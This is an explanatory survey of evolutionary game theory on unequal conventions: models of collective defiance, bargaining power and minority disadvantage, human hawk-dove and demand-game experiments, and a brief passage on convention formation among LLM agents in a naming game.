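If nobody can change or hide their tag, the lower group has to change what the upper group expects. In the models of Young and of Axtell and colleagues, this change begins with random errors. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) replaces those errors with deliberate acts, such as strikes and refusals to work, in which people give up an immediate payoff to demand a convention that would benefit their group.

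Their game has two contracts. With the shares used so far, the unequal contract gives the rich 70 and the poor 30, and the equal contract gives each side 50. If the two sides propose different contracts, both get nothing. This rule is stricter than the one in the demand game, where demands of 50 and 30 would succeed.

In this game, the poor abandon the unequal contract once three eighths of the rich propose the equal one, but the rich abandon it only once seven twelfths of the poor do so. If errors are random, the inequality therefore ends most easily when the rich offer equality by mistake. Hwang and colleagues find this implausible, since the people who challenge a convention are usually those who would gain from a new one. They cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which people departed from their best reply about 21 per cent of the time when that reply was the option they liked less,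 but only about 2 per cent when it was the one they preferred.

In the model, people propose the contract that favours their class, against their immediate interest, with a small probability ε. They propose the contract that their class likes less with probability ε^ι. When ι is 1, both departures are equally likely, as with random errors. When ι is larger, departures are more deliberate, and people rarely try a contract that would hurt their own class. The table shows the smallest number of people who must depart from each contract at the same time to overturn it.

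| | 100 rich and 100 poor | 100 rich and 200 poor |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors: to end the unequal contract | 38 rich | 38 rich |
| Random errors: to end the equal contract | 42 poor | 63 rich |
| Deliberate departures only: to end the unequal contract | 59 poor | 117 poor |
| Deliberate departures only: to end the equal contract | 63 rich | 63 rich |

The equal contract is harder to overturn than the unequal one in both populations if departures from the convention are random errors. If departures are deliberate and the poor outnumber the rich two to one, the unequal contract is harder to overturn.

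Hwang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for large populations. If the product of the two payoffs is higher under the equal contract, as it is here (2,500 against 2,100), the unequal contract is stochastically stable only when the poor outnumber the rich by a large enough margin and departures are deliberate enough. With these payoffs, the poor need to be only about 7 per cent more numerous, and ι must exceed 5/3. For example, if people defied a contract they disliked once in 100 choices, they would have to give up a contract they preferred less often than about once in 2,200.

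An unequal contract can prevail even when it is wasteful. A contract that gave the rich 60 and the poor 20 would produce a fifth less than the equal contract, but it would still be stochastically stable if the poor outnumbered the rich by about 31 per cent and departures from the convention were deliberate enough.

A small class of poor people is more likely than a large one to undo an unequal convention by chance, because a fixed proportion of the class must defy it at the same time. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of defying the convention, the chance that at least seven in 12 do so together is about 1 in 20,000. The chance that at least 14 in 24 do so is about 1 in 136 million. Large groups also often find it hard to act together because each member would rather leave the effort to others, but that is not the reason here.

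This calculation assumes that people decide independently. If a union or a church coordinated their decisions, their numbers might no longer be a disadvantage. Hwang and colleagues accept that real acts of defiance probably influence one another, so their result applies best to a lower class with little organisation.

### The end of serfdom in England

Hwang and colleagues apply the model to English serfdom. Serfs owed their lords labour and payments, including one when a daughter married. The system disappeared between 1350 and 1450, though no law abolished it. The Black Death had reduced the population by up to half in some areas, so in the model it would have taken fewer serfs to make lords give way.

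The records of one manor, Holywell-cum-Needingworth, show 21 individual refusals to perform labour services between 1288 and 1339, and 191 between 1353 and 1403, along with large strikes in 1353 and 1386. People who wanted a different convention were clearly challenging the old one.

But this case is better evidence that deliberate defiance causes change than that a smaller class made the difference, as the proposed disadvantage of large groups would imply. The plague also made labour scarce, which changed what each side could gain from the old contract. The model assumes a fixed rate of defiance and independent decisions, but refusals became about nine times as frequent, and people who strike together do not decide independently.

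Defiance can also fail for centuries. Many European languages have had a familiar and a respectful word for "you", such as *tu* and *vous* in French. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2017), in *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions*, report that people of different rank used these words unequally with each other for at least 500 years, despite repeated challenges.

Mobility can affect collective action by changing the size of the classes. In an earlier version of the model, from *Institutional Persistence and Change* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2013), the children of mixed couples joined the upper class if their parents' joint income was high enough. Higher barriers to joining the upper class kept more people in the lower class, which made the unequal contract more stable.

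### How change spreads between neighbours

The economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that interaction among neighbours can greatly shorten the wait for change, because it can start in a small area and spread.

Hwang and colleagues adapt Ellison's model to two classes. For example, landlords and villages might alternate around a ring, so that each landlord deals with the villages on either side and each village with two landlords. Every village has ten people, and at first everyone uses the unequal contract. If 12 of the 20 villagers who deal with one landlord demand the equal contract, that landlord does best to agree. Everyone in the two villages then does best to adopt it too, even though each village still has another landlord who insists on the old terms.

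The next landlord now deals with one village that demands equality and one that doesn't. If two people in the second village defy the convention, that landlord's best reply changes and the rest of the village follows. Equality can therefore spread around the ring one village at a time, with only two defiant people needed in each new village. If there were 1,000 landlords and each dealt with all 10,000 villagers, more than 5,800 villagers would have to defy the convention at once.

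The unequal contract can spread in the same way, and more easily. Starting from equality, two landlords on either side of a village can make it accept the unequal contract, and each further village takes only one more landlord. Neighbourhoods therefore speed up change but don't necessarily make equality more stable. Hwang and colleagues prove that the unequal contract is still stochastically stable on this ring if villages are large enough and departures from the convention are deliberate enough.

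When change spreads from neighbour to neighbour, the old and new conventions should exist side by side while it is under way. The desegregation of the southern United States before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 fits this pattern. Lunch counters in more than 100 cities desegregated within a year of the first sit-in, while in some towns the cinemas had desegregated but the drive-in theatres had not.

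### A complaints board

An outside authority can punish discrimination without requiring anyone in the lower group to refuse a bargain. *A Game-Theoretic Assessment of Anti-Discrimination Measures in Scientific Collaboration* (Berz 2024) simulates the internal complaints boards that German law requires employers to set up. Researchers bargain over credit for joint work, each demanding 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10. One group, such as women, makes up 20 per cent of the population.

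In each round, one colleague saw how a researcher treated members of both groups. A colleague who did not discriminate could recognise discrimination and reported it with some probability. A researcher who was reported got nothing from demanding 6 in that round.

The board worked well if researchers started with random demands. Without the board, 21 per cent of runs ended in discrimination, mostly against the minority. Fewer than 6 per cent of runs did so when colleagues reported more than 40 per cent of the discrimination they recognised.

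Reporting discrimination failed when the whole majority discriminated from the start. With a reporting rate of 10 per cent, the old convention survived in almost 90 per cent of runs. Higher reporting rates unsettled the convention but rarely replaced it with a fair one. Even when colleagues reported all the discrimination they recognised, only about 10 per cent of runs reached equal division, and most did not settle on any convention.

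One reason is that people who discriminated never reported others for it, so at first only the minority could complain. Berz gives the example of a majority member with two majority colleagues and one minority colleague. At a reporting rate of 40 per cent, the risk of being punished for discriminating is 40 per cent if all three colleagues are fair, but only 13 per cent if the two majority colleagues discriminate.

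The researchers in the model also responded only to the latest round. Someone who had just been punished would demand 5, go unpunished, and might then return to 6. Berz suggests that this cycle kept populations from settling. Making the runs ten times longer had almost no effect.

A longer memory might not have helped much either. Someone who considered the average risk would stop demanding 6 only if the chance of punishment exceeded one in six. If a fifth of that person's colleagues belonged to the minority and only they complained, those colleagues would have to report more than five sixths of the discrimination they saw. Berz found that training and organisational measures, which help employers detect discrimination themselves, worked much better even where few people were aware of it.

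### What each remedy needs

The remedies differ in how much the first person to try them loses. The table uses bargains between groups in the 30/50/70 game, where a member of the lower group starts with 30.

| Remedy | What the first person gets | What it needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit: joining the upper group | 50 | A way into the group, and new demands to match | Barriers of income or descent |
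| Disguise: being hard to identify | 50 when it works | Frequent mistakes, especially about the upper group | Another marker that is still clear |
| Coordination: refusing the old terms together | 0 until the other side gives way | Enough people who defy the convention at once | A large class with little organisation |
| Outside enforcement: punishing discrimination | 30 until the other side changes | Witnesses who recognise and report it, or an authority that looks for it | Witnesses who discriminate themselves |

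Exit and disguise can spread without organisation because they benefit the people who use them from the start, but they may leave those who cannot use them worse off. Collective defiance can end the convention for everyone if somebody bears the early losses. Kofi Bright and colleagues therefore expect moral persuasion alone to achieve little, and recommend reducing the losses people face when they take part in collective bargaining and social movements.

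A strike fund is one way to undo an unequal convention. If it pays 30 to anyone in the lower group whose bargain fails, demanding 50 can never bring them less than demanding 30. The fund raises the lower group's disagreement point, so its members can ask for half without waiting for others.

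## Which side gets the larger share

When two groups are identical, chance decides which one gets the larger share. Differences in wealth, size or speed of learning can make one group much more likely to get it. In many bargains, one side starts with more to fall back on if there is no deal. For example, a landlord who finds no tenant may have savings, while a tenant who finds no land may go hungry.

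### A better fallback

In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) use the disagreement point to represent power, because people with more to fall back on can risk larger demands. Economists have applied this idea to marriage since around 1980, treating divorce as the failed bargain. Their models predict that women will do more of the housework because, on average, women earn less, more often have to share their earnings with children after a divorce, and have poorer prospects of remarrying. LaCroix and O'Connor stress that this is only one aspect of power. A powerful person might also remove some of the other side's options, make them less attractive, or change what the other side believes about those options.

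Suppose that the strong side in the 30/50/70 game has a disagreement point of *D* and the weak side has one of 0. If the weak side demands 70, the strong side can get 30 by demanding 30, or *D* by demanding more and letting the bargain fail. Once *D* passes 30, failure is better, so the outcome in which the strong side takes 30 is no longer an equilibrium. Equal division stops being an equilibrium when *D* passes 50, because the strong side can then gain by demanding 70 and letting the bargain fail. Once *D* passes 70, the strong side prefers no agreement to any of the three divisions. To be sure of getting *D*, it would have to refuse to bargain, since every demand succeeds against a partner who demands 30.

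The Nash bargaining solution changes gradually instead. If the two sides can divide the 100 however they like and care only about the amount they receive, the strong side's share *x* is the one that maximises

*(x − D) × (100 − x), which gives x = D + (100 − D)/2*

The strong side gets what it could have had anyway, plus half of what remains.

| Strong side's fallback *D* | Its share in the Nash solution | Its possible shares in the 30/50/70 game |
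|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30, 50 or 70 |
| 20 | 60 | 30, 50 or 70 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 or 70 |
| 60 | 80 | 70 |
| 80 | 90 | none that it would accept |

In the last row, the weak side would gladly take 10, but the 30/50/70 game does not let anyone ask for so little.

A fallback below 30 leaves all three conventions possible but changes how likely they are. With no fallback, someone who demands 50 switches to demanding 30 once more than 40 per cent of the opponents they remember demanded 70. The threshold rises to 50 per cent with a fallback of 10 and to about 67 per cent with a fallback of 20.

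A modest fallback can also change the long-run result. In Young's model with samples of 20 and no fallback, six errors could make a side with 70 lower its demand, while overturning equal division took eight. If the side with 70 has a fallback of 10, it lowers its demand after seven errors, and with a fallback of 20, after eight. The weak side still gives up equal division after eight. When the fallback is above 20, the convention that favours the strong side is therefore the hardest to leave. The Nash solution also passes 60, the midpoint between 50 and 70, when the fallback rises above 20.

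LaCroix and O'Connor illustrate the effect on learning with two players who can each demand 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10. The first player remembers the second demanding 5 once and 6 three times. Without a fallback, the first player does best to demand 4, and the second learns to demand 6 permanently. With a fallback of 4, demanding 5 yields an average of 4.25 units against the remembered demands, slightly more than the certain 4 units from demanding 4. The first player therefore holds out for 5, and in their example the second player eventually concedes.

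In 2017, Justin Bruner and O'Connor ran simulations in which everyone in one group had the same higher disagreement point, the payoff a bargainer gets if no deal is reached. According to LaCroix and O'Connor, this made that group more likely to end up demanding High. The group with the higher disagreement point also usually gained in simulations by Popa-Wyatt and colleagues. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) found that people responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts, so people may use such an advantage less fully than simulated bargainers do.

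### When today's share becomes tomorrow's fallback

Power can also result from earlier bargains. In *The Origins of Unfairness*, O'Connor considers groups whose gains from one bargain raise their disagreement point in the next. LaCroix and O'Connor describe this as a cycle in which power brings an economic advantage, which brings more power. They connect it to Susan Moller Okin's argument that inequality within marriage helps perpetuate women's disadvantage.

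A convention that began by chance can eliminate the alternatives. Suppose one group gets 70 and the other 30, and each can later fall back on half of its share. The fallbacks are then 35 and 15, so the group with 70 would no longer accept 30, although it would still accept 50. If each group can fall back on three quarters of its share, the larger fallback is 52.5, and that group would refuse an equal split too.

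Inequality does not always grow in this way. If one side has a fallback of 20 and the other has none, the Nash solution gives them 60 and 40. If each side's next fallback is half of what it just received, the fallbacks become 30 and 20, the next shares are 55 and 45, and the gap keeps shrinking. If each side instead keeps its old fallback and adds a tenth of its share to it, the fallbacks become 26 and 4, and the next shares are 61 and 39.

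When shares can adjust freely, a gap grows only if people accumulate part of what they gain. A fixed convention can preserve inequality even without accumulation. Under a 70/30 convention, if each group's fallback is half of its last share, the fallbacks are 35 and 15 every time, and neither group gains by abandoning the convention alone.

### A few powerful members

Individual fallbacks do not explain why women who earn at least as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework. LaCroix and O'Connor suggest that people bargain according to what they expect from a whole group. They simulated two groups of equal size in which each person chose the best reply to the opponents they remembered. Only a few members of group B had any fallback, and everyone else was identical.

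In a population of ten, a single powerful B made all the Bs more likely to end up demanding High and less likely to end up demanding Low. The As remembered that person's demands as demands made by Bs, and so learned to ask less of Bs in general. One powerful person had less effect in a larger population, but four among 40 people had a stronger effect than one among ten. Powerful members helped their group even when their fallback was no higher than the Low demand. They could still accept Low if a convention required it, but they held out for longer while the convention was forming.

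The advantage depends on people applying what they learn from one partner to others. In one version, people remembered each partner separately and used their general experience only when they did not yet know a partner well. Ordinary Bs still benefited, and in larger populations they did almost as well as powerful ones. But when everyone had a single permanent partner from the start, only the powerful Bs gained.

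If people instead met at random for 100 rounds before settling with a partner, ordinary Bs gained again. With a fallback of 4.5 units, about 90 per cent of powerful Bs and 31 per cent of ordinary Bs ended up demanding High. That 31 per cent was twice what LaCroix and O'Connor would expect without a difference in power.

A group can benefit from its powerful members even if they don't outnumber the other group's, as long as people notice them more. When each group had four powerful members but people observed those in group B twice as often, B gained the advantage. LaCroix and O'Connor compare this to American media that often show white people as wealthy and Black people as poor.

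Powerful members of a disadvantaged group can lose for the same reason. In another version of the model, fallbacks varied within both groups and averaged 3 in one and 2 in the other. A convention could then give the smaller share to someone whose fallback was better than their partner's. LaCroix and O'Connor give the example of Viola Desmond, an elite member of the Black community in Nova Scotia. In 1946, a theatre had her violently removed from a section unofficially reserved for white people. In the model, a person whose fallback exceeds the Low demand can sometimes hold out alone, but the rest of their group still concedes.

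### Why smaller groups often concede first

Group size can favour one side even if everyone has the same fallback. The explanation comes from biology, where Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed in 2003 that the slower-evolving of two species can gain an advantage when both benefit from coordinating but prefer different outcomes. They called this the Red King effect. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) compares it to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other driver, who can still steer, has to turn.

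Bruner's *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (2017) applied the idea to social groups. If a population is 90 per cent Blue and 10 per cent Green, and people meet at random, about nine in ten of a Green's bargains are with Blues, while only about one in ten of a Blue's are with Greens. Greens therefore have much more at stake in how they treat Blues than Blues have in how they treat Greens.

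This makes the smaller group change faster under the replicator dynamics. Suppose a new demand yields 50 per cent more in bargains with the other group, and bargains within and between groups otherwise give the same payoff. The new demand raises a Green's overall payoff by 45 per cent but a Blue's by only 5 per cent, so it spreads much faster among Greens.

Whether Greens gain from changing first depends on which demand does best at the start. Bruner's players demand 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10. If a third of Blues make each demand, a Green averages 4 units from demanding 4, about 3.3 from demanding 5, and 2 from demanding 6. Greens therefore start to demand 4 before Blues have changed much. Blues then slowly learn to demand 6 from Greens, and the best reply for Greens is still 4.

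When the groups were the same size, nearly 60 per cent of Bruner's runs ended in equal division, and each group took the larger share in about half of the rest. When the minority made up 1 per cent of the population, the majority took the larger share in about 62 per cent of runs, and the minority did so in fewer than 7 per cent.

The disadvantage did not become less likely with assortment, when people met members of their own group more often than they would by chance. If a minority makes up 20 per cent of the population and people meet at random, minority members have 80 per cent of their encounters with the majority, while majority members have 20 per cent of theirs with the minority. With the amount of assortment in one of Bruner's examples, these figures fall to 64 and 16 per cent. Minority members still meet the other group four times as often as majority members do, although they face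 the bad terms less often than under random meeting.

Bruner found no effect, however, when the same fraction of each group switched to its best reply in every period. But O'Connor found the Red King without imitation, among bargainers who made their best reply to remembered opponents. These bargainers updated their memories of the other group only when they met its members, so the minority again learned faster. The effect depends on whether people learn faster when they have more encounters.

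In a population of 20 where people could demand 45, 50 or 55 per cent, O'Connor found that the larger group could become almost certain to get the larger share. The effect was much weaker when the possible demands were 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Even a group that made up 90 per cent of the population ended up demanding 70 per cent in only about 20 per cent of runs. Group size alone is therefore a weak explanation for a 70/30 split.

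### When the faster learner gains

Learning quickly helps the smaller group if a high demand is a good reply at the start. Biologists call this advantage for the faster side the Red Queen effect. The table shows each demand's average payoff against opponents who make all demands equally often, alongside the effect that O'Connor found in simulations.

| Possible demands | Average from Low | Average from Medium | Average from High | Who gains from the difference in size |
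|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 90 | 10 | 33.3 | 30 | smaller group |
| 20, 50, 80 | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | smaller group |
| 30, 50, 70 | 30 | 33.3 | 23.3 | larger group |
| 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 33.3 | 20 | larger group |
| 45, 50, 55 | 45 | 33.3 | 18.3 | larger group |

The smaller group gains when High has a higher payoff than Low at the start, and the larger group gains when Low has the higher payoff. Medium is the best first reply in the top three rows, which helps explain why group size has less effect there. In the simulations with demands of 20, 50 and 80, most runs ended in equal division regardless of group size.

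The effect can also reverse in other games. Bruner considered two groups that want to meet but prefer different places, one a coffeehouse and the other a teahouse. When the minority made up 5 per cent of the population, more than 64 per cent of runs ended with the two groups always meeting at the minority's favourite place. Members of the minority could start by going where they liked, because enough of the majority happened to be there.

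*Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022) reports a similar reversal when bargaining is coercive. From neutral starting conditions, majorities gain when conflict does a lot of damage, and minorities gain when it does little. The same explanation fits, since backing down is a more attractive first reply when a fight would do more damage.

Several common features of real groups make the Red King more likely than the Red Queen. One is risk aversion, which favoured the larger group in O'Connor's simulations even with demands of 20, 50 and 80. A small but certain share became more attractive than the chance of a large one, so the minority conceded sooner. O'Connor cites a study by Luigi Guiso and Monica Paiella in which people with fewer assets were more risk-averse. A small, poor group may therefore be at a greater disadvantage than a small, wealthy one.

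Suspicion of strangers has a similar effect. In one version, people who had never met the other group sometimes started by demanding High. Members of the minority soon met many such demands and learned to accommodate them, while the majority learned too slowly to do the same. In the 30/50/70 game with a 90 per cent majority, the share of runs in which the majority took 70 rose from about 20 to 85 per cent as suspicion increased. The effect was also stronger when people already expected that the majority should get more. O'Connor suggests that discrimination could spread this way to a workplace when the first few members of a disadvantaged group join it.

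A small group may be more likely to fall into an unequal convention, but it may also be better able to overturn that convention, as it is in the model of Hwang and colleagues.

Because people belong to several groups at once, the relevant group can be very small. Suppose that a fifth of a workforce are women, a fifth are Black, and the two are independent. Black women then make up 4 per cent of the workforce. If encounters are random, 96 per cent of a Black woman's encounters are with people outside that group, while only 4 per cent of other workers' encounters are with Black women. That is a ratio of 24 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 between women and men. O'Connor, Kofi Bright and Bruner extended the bargaining models to intersectional disadvantage, and O'Connor includes their work among the models in which minority status alone can lead to lower shares. The larger ratio has an effect only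 if others treat Black women as a distinct group, rather than responding only to gender or only to race.

*The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* questions how much these models reveal about real discrimination. It argues that the models, in their present form, get no strong support from their resemblance to real situations, from empirical confirmation, or from their use as explanations of how discrimination could possibly arise. Bruner claims only that group size could put minorities at a disadvantage, not that it explains most real cases. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* reports a laboratory test of this hypothesis. But observing that a minority gets less in some society would not be enough to confirm it, because differences in power or earlier discrimination could produce the same result.

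### Whether the Nash solution is fair

In 2021, Bruner argued that when parties are in unequal positions, evolution tends towards the Nash solution. This extends Skyrms's explanation of equal sharing, since the Nash solution is an equal split when two people have the same fallback and value the resource in the same way. Young's theorem supports Bruner's argument in cases where people follow precedent and rarely make mistakes.

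Bruner's own work on group size shows why the tendency may not appear in the shorter run. A majority and a minority with equal fallbacks should divide equally under the Nash solution, but a very small minority usually received less. People with the same fallback also get different shares through power by association. The Nash solution is therefore a better guide to the long run, when rare errors can overturn groups' first conventions, than to the convention a particular society will have.

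Even if evolution did lead to the Nash bargaining solution, the result might not be fair. Nash derived the solution from four conditions. A settlement should waste nothing and treat identically placed parties alike. It should not depend on the scale used to measure each person's utility, or change if the parties lose options they would not have chosen anyway.

When people care only about the amount they receive, these conditions lead them to share the gains from agreement equally. A landlord with a fallback of 40 gets 70 and a tenant with none gets 30, so each is 30 better off than without a bargain. This seems fair if the landlord's 40 is rightfully theirs and they are dividing only what they produce together.

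However, none of the four conditions concerns how the landlord got the 40, so the division is the same whether the landlord saved it or took it from the tenant's family. Threats can also change the division. If both sides have a fallback of 20, they divide equally. If the landlord can credibly threaten to destroy the tenant's reserve unless they agree, the tenant's fallback drops to 0 and the shares become 60 and 40. The landlord gains 10 without contributing anything or carrying out the threat.

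A division that benefits both sides may still be unfair. LaCroix and O'Connor cite the philosopher Ann Cudd, who argues that people can be oppressed even when they choose freely and rationally among their options. A tenant who accepts 30 because the alternative is hunger makes the best available choice, but this does not justify the conditions that left no better one. The Nash solution can be a fair way to divide the gains from cooperation only if the fallbacks are themselves fair.

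An unequal fallback matters less if it comes with the role and people take turns as landlords than if it belongs to particular families.

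## Experiments with people and with AI agents

People come to an experiment with habits, unlike simulated bargainers, whose starting demands the modeller sets. It is therefore hard to tell what people learn during an experiment from what they already believed. Nydegger and Owen's players all split a dollar evenly, for example, but they may have done so out of habit.

The crop shares that Young and Burke recorded on Illinois farms point to the influence of custom, but nobody can observe how those shares would have developed if tenants had sometimes become landlords. In experiments, researchers can vary who meets whom, and several have used games in which people cannot default to an equal split.

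### One population or two

One such game is John Maynard Smith's hawk-dove, in which each player either fights for a resource (Hawk) or gives way (Dove). *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) used the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Column plays Hawk | Column plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Hawk** | 0, 0 | **15, 3** |
| **Row plays Dove** | **3, 15** | 9, 9 |

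Hawk and Dove are each the best reply to the other. In a single population where a fraction *h* plays Hawk, a Hawk averages 15 × (1 − *h*) and a Dove averages 9 − 6*h*. The two are equal when *h* is 2/3. Everyone then averages 5, compared with 9 if everyone played Dove. This mixture is the counterpart of the fractious state.

The mixture is unstable if there are two groups and members of each meet only members of the other. Suppose 70 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second play Hawk. In the first group, Hawk earns 6 and Dove earns 5.4, so Hawk spreads. In the second, Hawk earns 4.5 and Dove earns 4.8, so Dove spreads. This should continue until everyone in the first group plays Hawk and earns 15, and everyone in the second plays Dove and earns 3.

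Oprea and colleagues tested both predictions on the same people. They ran eight sessions with a total of 94 students, usually 12 per session. Each session had 20 two-minute periods, during which players could switch between Hawk and Dove as often as they liked. A screen showed their earnings and their opponents' average choice. In ten periods, each player's payoff depended on everyone else in the session. In the other ten, the session was split into two halves, and each player's payoff depended only on the members of the opposite half. The instructions described both arrangements, but players did not know which one was in use or which half they belonged to.

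The table shows the results of the two arrangements by the end of a period. The first row compares the half that played Hawk more often with the other half. Chance alone should produce a gap of about 21 percentage points between them. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone earns the same. It would be 33 per cent here if one half earned 15 each and the other half 3 each.

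| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in Hawk play between the halves | 23 points | 60 points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 55% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | very low | about 27% |

In one population, about two thirds of players chose Hawk within seconds, as the theory predicts. In two populations, one half came to play mostly Hawk and the other mostly Dove, which reduced waste but left one half worse off. After two minutes, an average of one person in the more aggressive half was still playing Dove, and one or two people in the other half were still playing Hawk. The payoffs may explain this difference, since someone facing only Doves gains 6 by playing Hawk, while someone facing only Hawks gains just 3 by playing Dove.

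Because the players did not know about the halves, loyalty to a group cannot explain the result. The players also did not need a tag to recognise each other, because someone who meets only members of the other group can follow an unequal convention by always doing the same thing. The experiment therefore resembles Young's model of landlords and tenants more than the model of Axtell and colleagues, where people also bargain within their own group and must treat the two kinds of partner differently.

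Unequal conventions also tended to persist from one period to the next, though chance could overturn them. At the start of every period, the computer assigned each person a random first action. In some periods this left more than two thirds of one half playing Hawk and fewer than two thirds of the other. If this favoured the half that had won the previous period, that half won again about 90 per cent of the time. If it favoured the other half, each was about equally likely to win. When the random start did not separate the halves, the previous winners usually won again. Some of this persistence could be because one half contained more aggressive people, but that cannot explain the effect of the random starts.

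However, people did not give in immediately. In the two-population periods, the share playing Hawk first jumped to two thirds or more, and began to fall only after 10 or 15 seconds. The jump was sharpest in the later periods, when players had more experience. Oprea and colleagues suggest that players were pursuing vendettas, which faded as fighting kept costing them money. This looks like a brief version of the deliberate defiance in Hwang and colleagues' model, although the players could not have known they were defying a group.

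Earlier experiments had found much less separation. In a 1996 study by Friedman, people played each game 10 to 16 times in a row. Oprea and colleagues report that two populations in that study came within one player of the predicted unequal outcome in only 14 per cent of cases, and remained within two players of the equal mixture in 81 per cent. Van Huyck and colleagues had people play a symmetric bargaining game with three possible actions for up to 70 rounds. They found no convergence in one population and only weak evidence of it in two.

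The later experiment gave people many more chances to adjust and let them respond to the average of all their opponents instead of one partner at a time. Both features probably speed up learning. The results therefore support the models' account of the outcome of learning, but people who bargain once a week and see only their own partners could take far longer to reach it.

### Visible colours and partial mixing

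In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination, Co-operation and Perceptions of Fairness* (2002), Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Yanis Varoufakis gave people meaningless red or blue labels and had them play hawk-dove. A convention developed that favoured one colour. When the experimenters added a cooperative option, people with the disadvantaged colour tended to cooperate with each other. This contrasts with the simulated run in which a united upper group dominated a divided lower one.

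Groups in ordinary life are rarely as separate as the two halves in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues. Suppose that players cannot see each other's group and that a fraction *k* of everyone's encounters are within their own group. If one group always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove, a member of the Dove group meets a Hawk in a fraction 1 − *k* of encounters. Dove is the best reply only if this fraction exceeds two thirds, so the groups keep playing opposite strategies only when *k* is below one third.

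| Encounters within one's own group | Where learning leads, with the payoffs above |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | One group always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | One group always plays Hawk and the other sometimes does |
| More than 1/2 | Two thirds of each group play Hawk |

When 40 per cent of encounters are within the group, for example, members of the weaker group should play Hawk one time in six. Once more than half of encounters are within the group, the lasting difference between groups disappears, because members of an aggressive group fight each other too often to keep their advantage.

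Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk–dove games*, worked out these three regions in general and tested them on people who could change their actions continuously. The results largely agreed with the theory. This is the closest experimental test of partly exchanged roles, but it differs from Young's model because players in partly mixed populations cannot see any roles and have to use the same action against everyone. Young's landlords and tenants know their role in each bargain, so someone who changes places can also change their demand.

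Young's theorem describes the very long run, whereas the amount of mixing in the hawk-dove game determines where ordinary learning leads, without several errors having to happen at once. A little mixing may therefore have almost no effect during an experiment, even if it would matter eventually.

### Why hawk-dove is only a partial test

None of these experiments includes an equal division that can sustain itself, which is the strongest alternative to an unequal convention. In hawk-dove, two Doves receive 9 each and waste nothing, but this outcome is unstable because either could get 15 by switching to Hawk. Equal division can sustain itself in the 30/50/70 demand game because someone who demands 70 from a partner demanding 50 gets nothing.

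Hawk-dove is more like the 30/50/70 game without the Medium demand. O'Connor classes hawk-dove with games like the division of paid work and housework, and cites simulations by Hoffmann and by Amadae and Watts in which one of two groups can end up always playing Dove.

The experiments can therefore show that separate groups learn to move away from a wasteful mixture, even when the result is very unequal. They don't test whether people would choose an unequal convention over a stable equal one, because players have no third option that gives both of them half and leaves a greedy player worse off.

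The experiments provide some evidence about motives. If players had been willing to give up money for equal earnings, or had simply avoided risk, they would have played Dove more often than the theory predicts. Oprea and colleagues found that players did not do so.

### Testing the disadvantage of small groups

*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* describes an experiment with a demand game that left out the equal split. People could ask for only 4 or 6 of 10 units. The experimenters did this to keep players' sense of fairness from hiding the effect of group size, known as the cultural Red King. They also avoided the word "demand" and simply told people to choose 4 or 6.

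The experiment involved 112 people in 14 sessions of eight. Ten sessions took place online and four in a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. In each session, the computer placed six people in a majority and two in a minority, and each person bargained only with members of the other group. Over 100 rounds, each minority member bargained 100 times and each majority member about 33 times. The players did not know that there were groups. They received $7 for taking part and up to $6 more, depending on their results in five randomly chosen rounds.

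In the first 20 rounds, the two groups asked for 4 almost equally often. In the last 20 rounds, minority members asked for 4 in 69 per cent of their bargains and majority members in 50 per cent. The gap had grown by 17 percentage points, which fits the theory's prediction that a gap caused by learning would widen over time.

| Last 20 rounds | Number of sessions |
|---|---|
| Minority asked for 4 more often, by over 25 points | 7 |
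| Minority asked for 4 more often, by a smaller margin | 2 |
| Majority asked for 4 more often, by a smaller margin | 4 |
| Majority asked for 4 more often, by over 25 points | 1 |

The final gap is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but with only 14 sessions the test had a 58 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size. The experimenters call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. More than half of the combined difference comes from two sessions, in which the gaps were 74 and 92 percentage points.

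Most sessions did not reach a clear convention. In one, the minority asked for 4 in 90 per cent of its bargains, so a majority member could expect 5.4 units from asking for 6. Majority members still asked for 4 in 44 per cent of their bargains. The experimenters suggest that some people avoided risk or disliked taking the larger share.

Another possibility is that majority members had not finished learning. By the end, they had bargained only a third as often as minority members. The experiment needed this difference in experience because the theory depends on it, but the difference makes it hard to tell whether the gap would have lasted. A longer experiment could show whether the majority eventually learns to demand more, as it does in the models.

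The result supports the claim that people who bargain more often with another group may learn to concede to it, even if they do not know the group exists. It does not show that this would happen when equal division is available.

### Conventions among AI agents

Experiments with AI agents face the same problem of separating learning from earlier habits. An agent here is a program that describes a situation to a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and carries out the choice the model writes. The models learned from human writing, including discussions of fairness and reports of bargaining experiments. When an agent behaves like a person, it may be reproducing what people have written instead of responding to what has happened in the game.

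*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports an experiment in which agents played a naming game, where two agents succeed if they choose the same name. Populations settled on shared names without central direction. The names have no moral content, and human writing gives no strong reason to prefer one to another, so this result is better evidence of learning in play than an equal split would be. But it does not matter to any agent which name wins, so the game does not show how agents would settle a conflict over who gets more.

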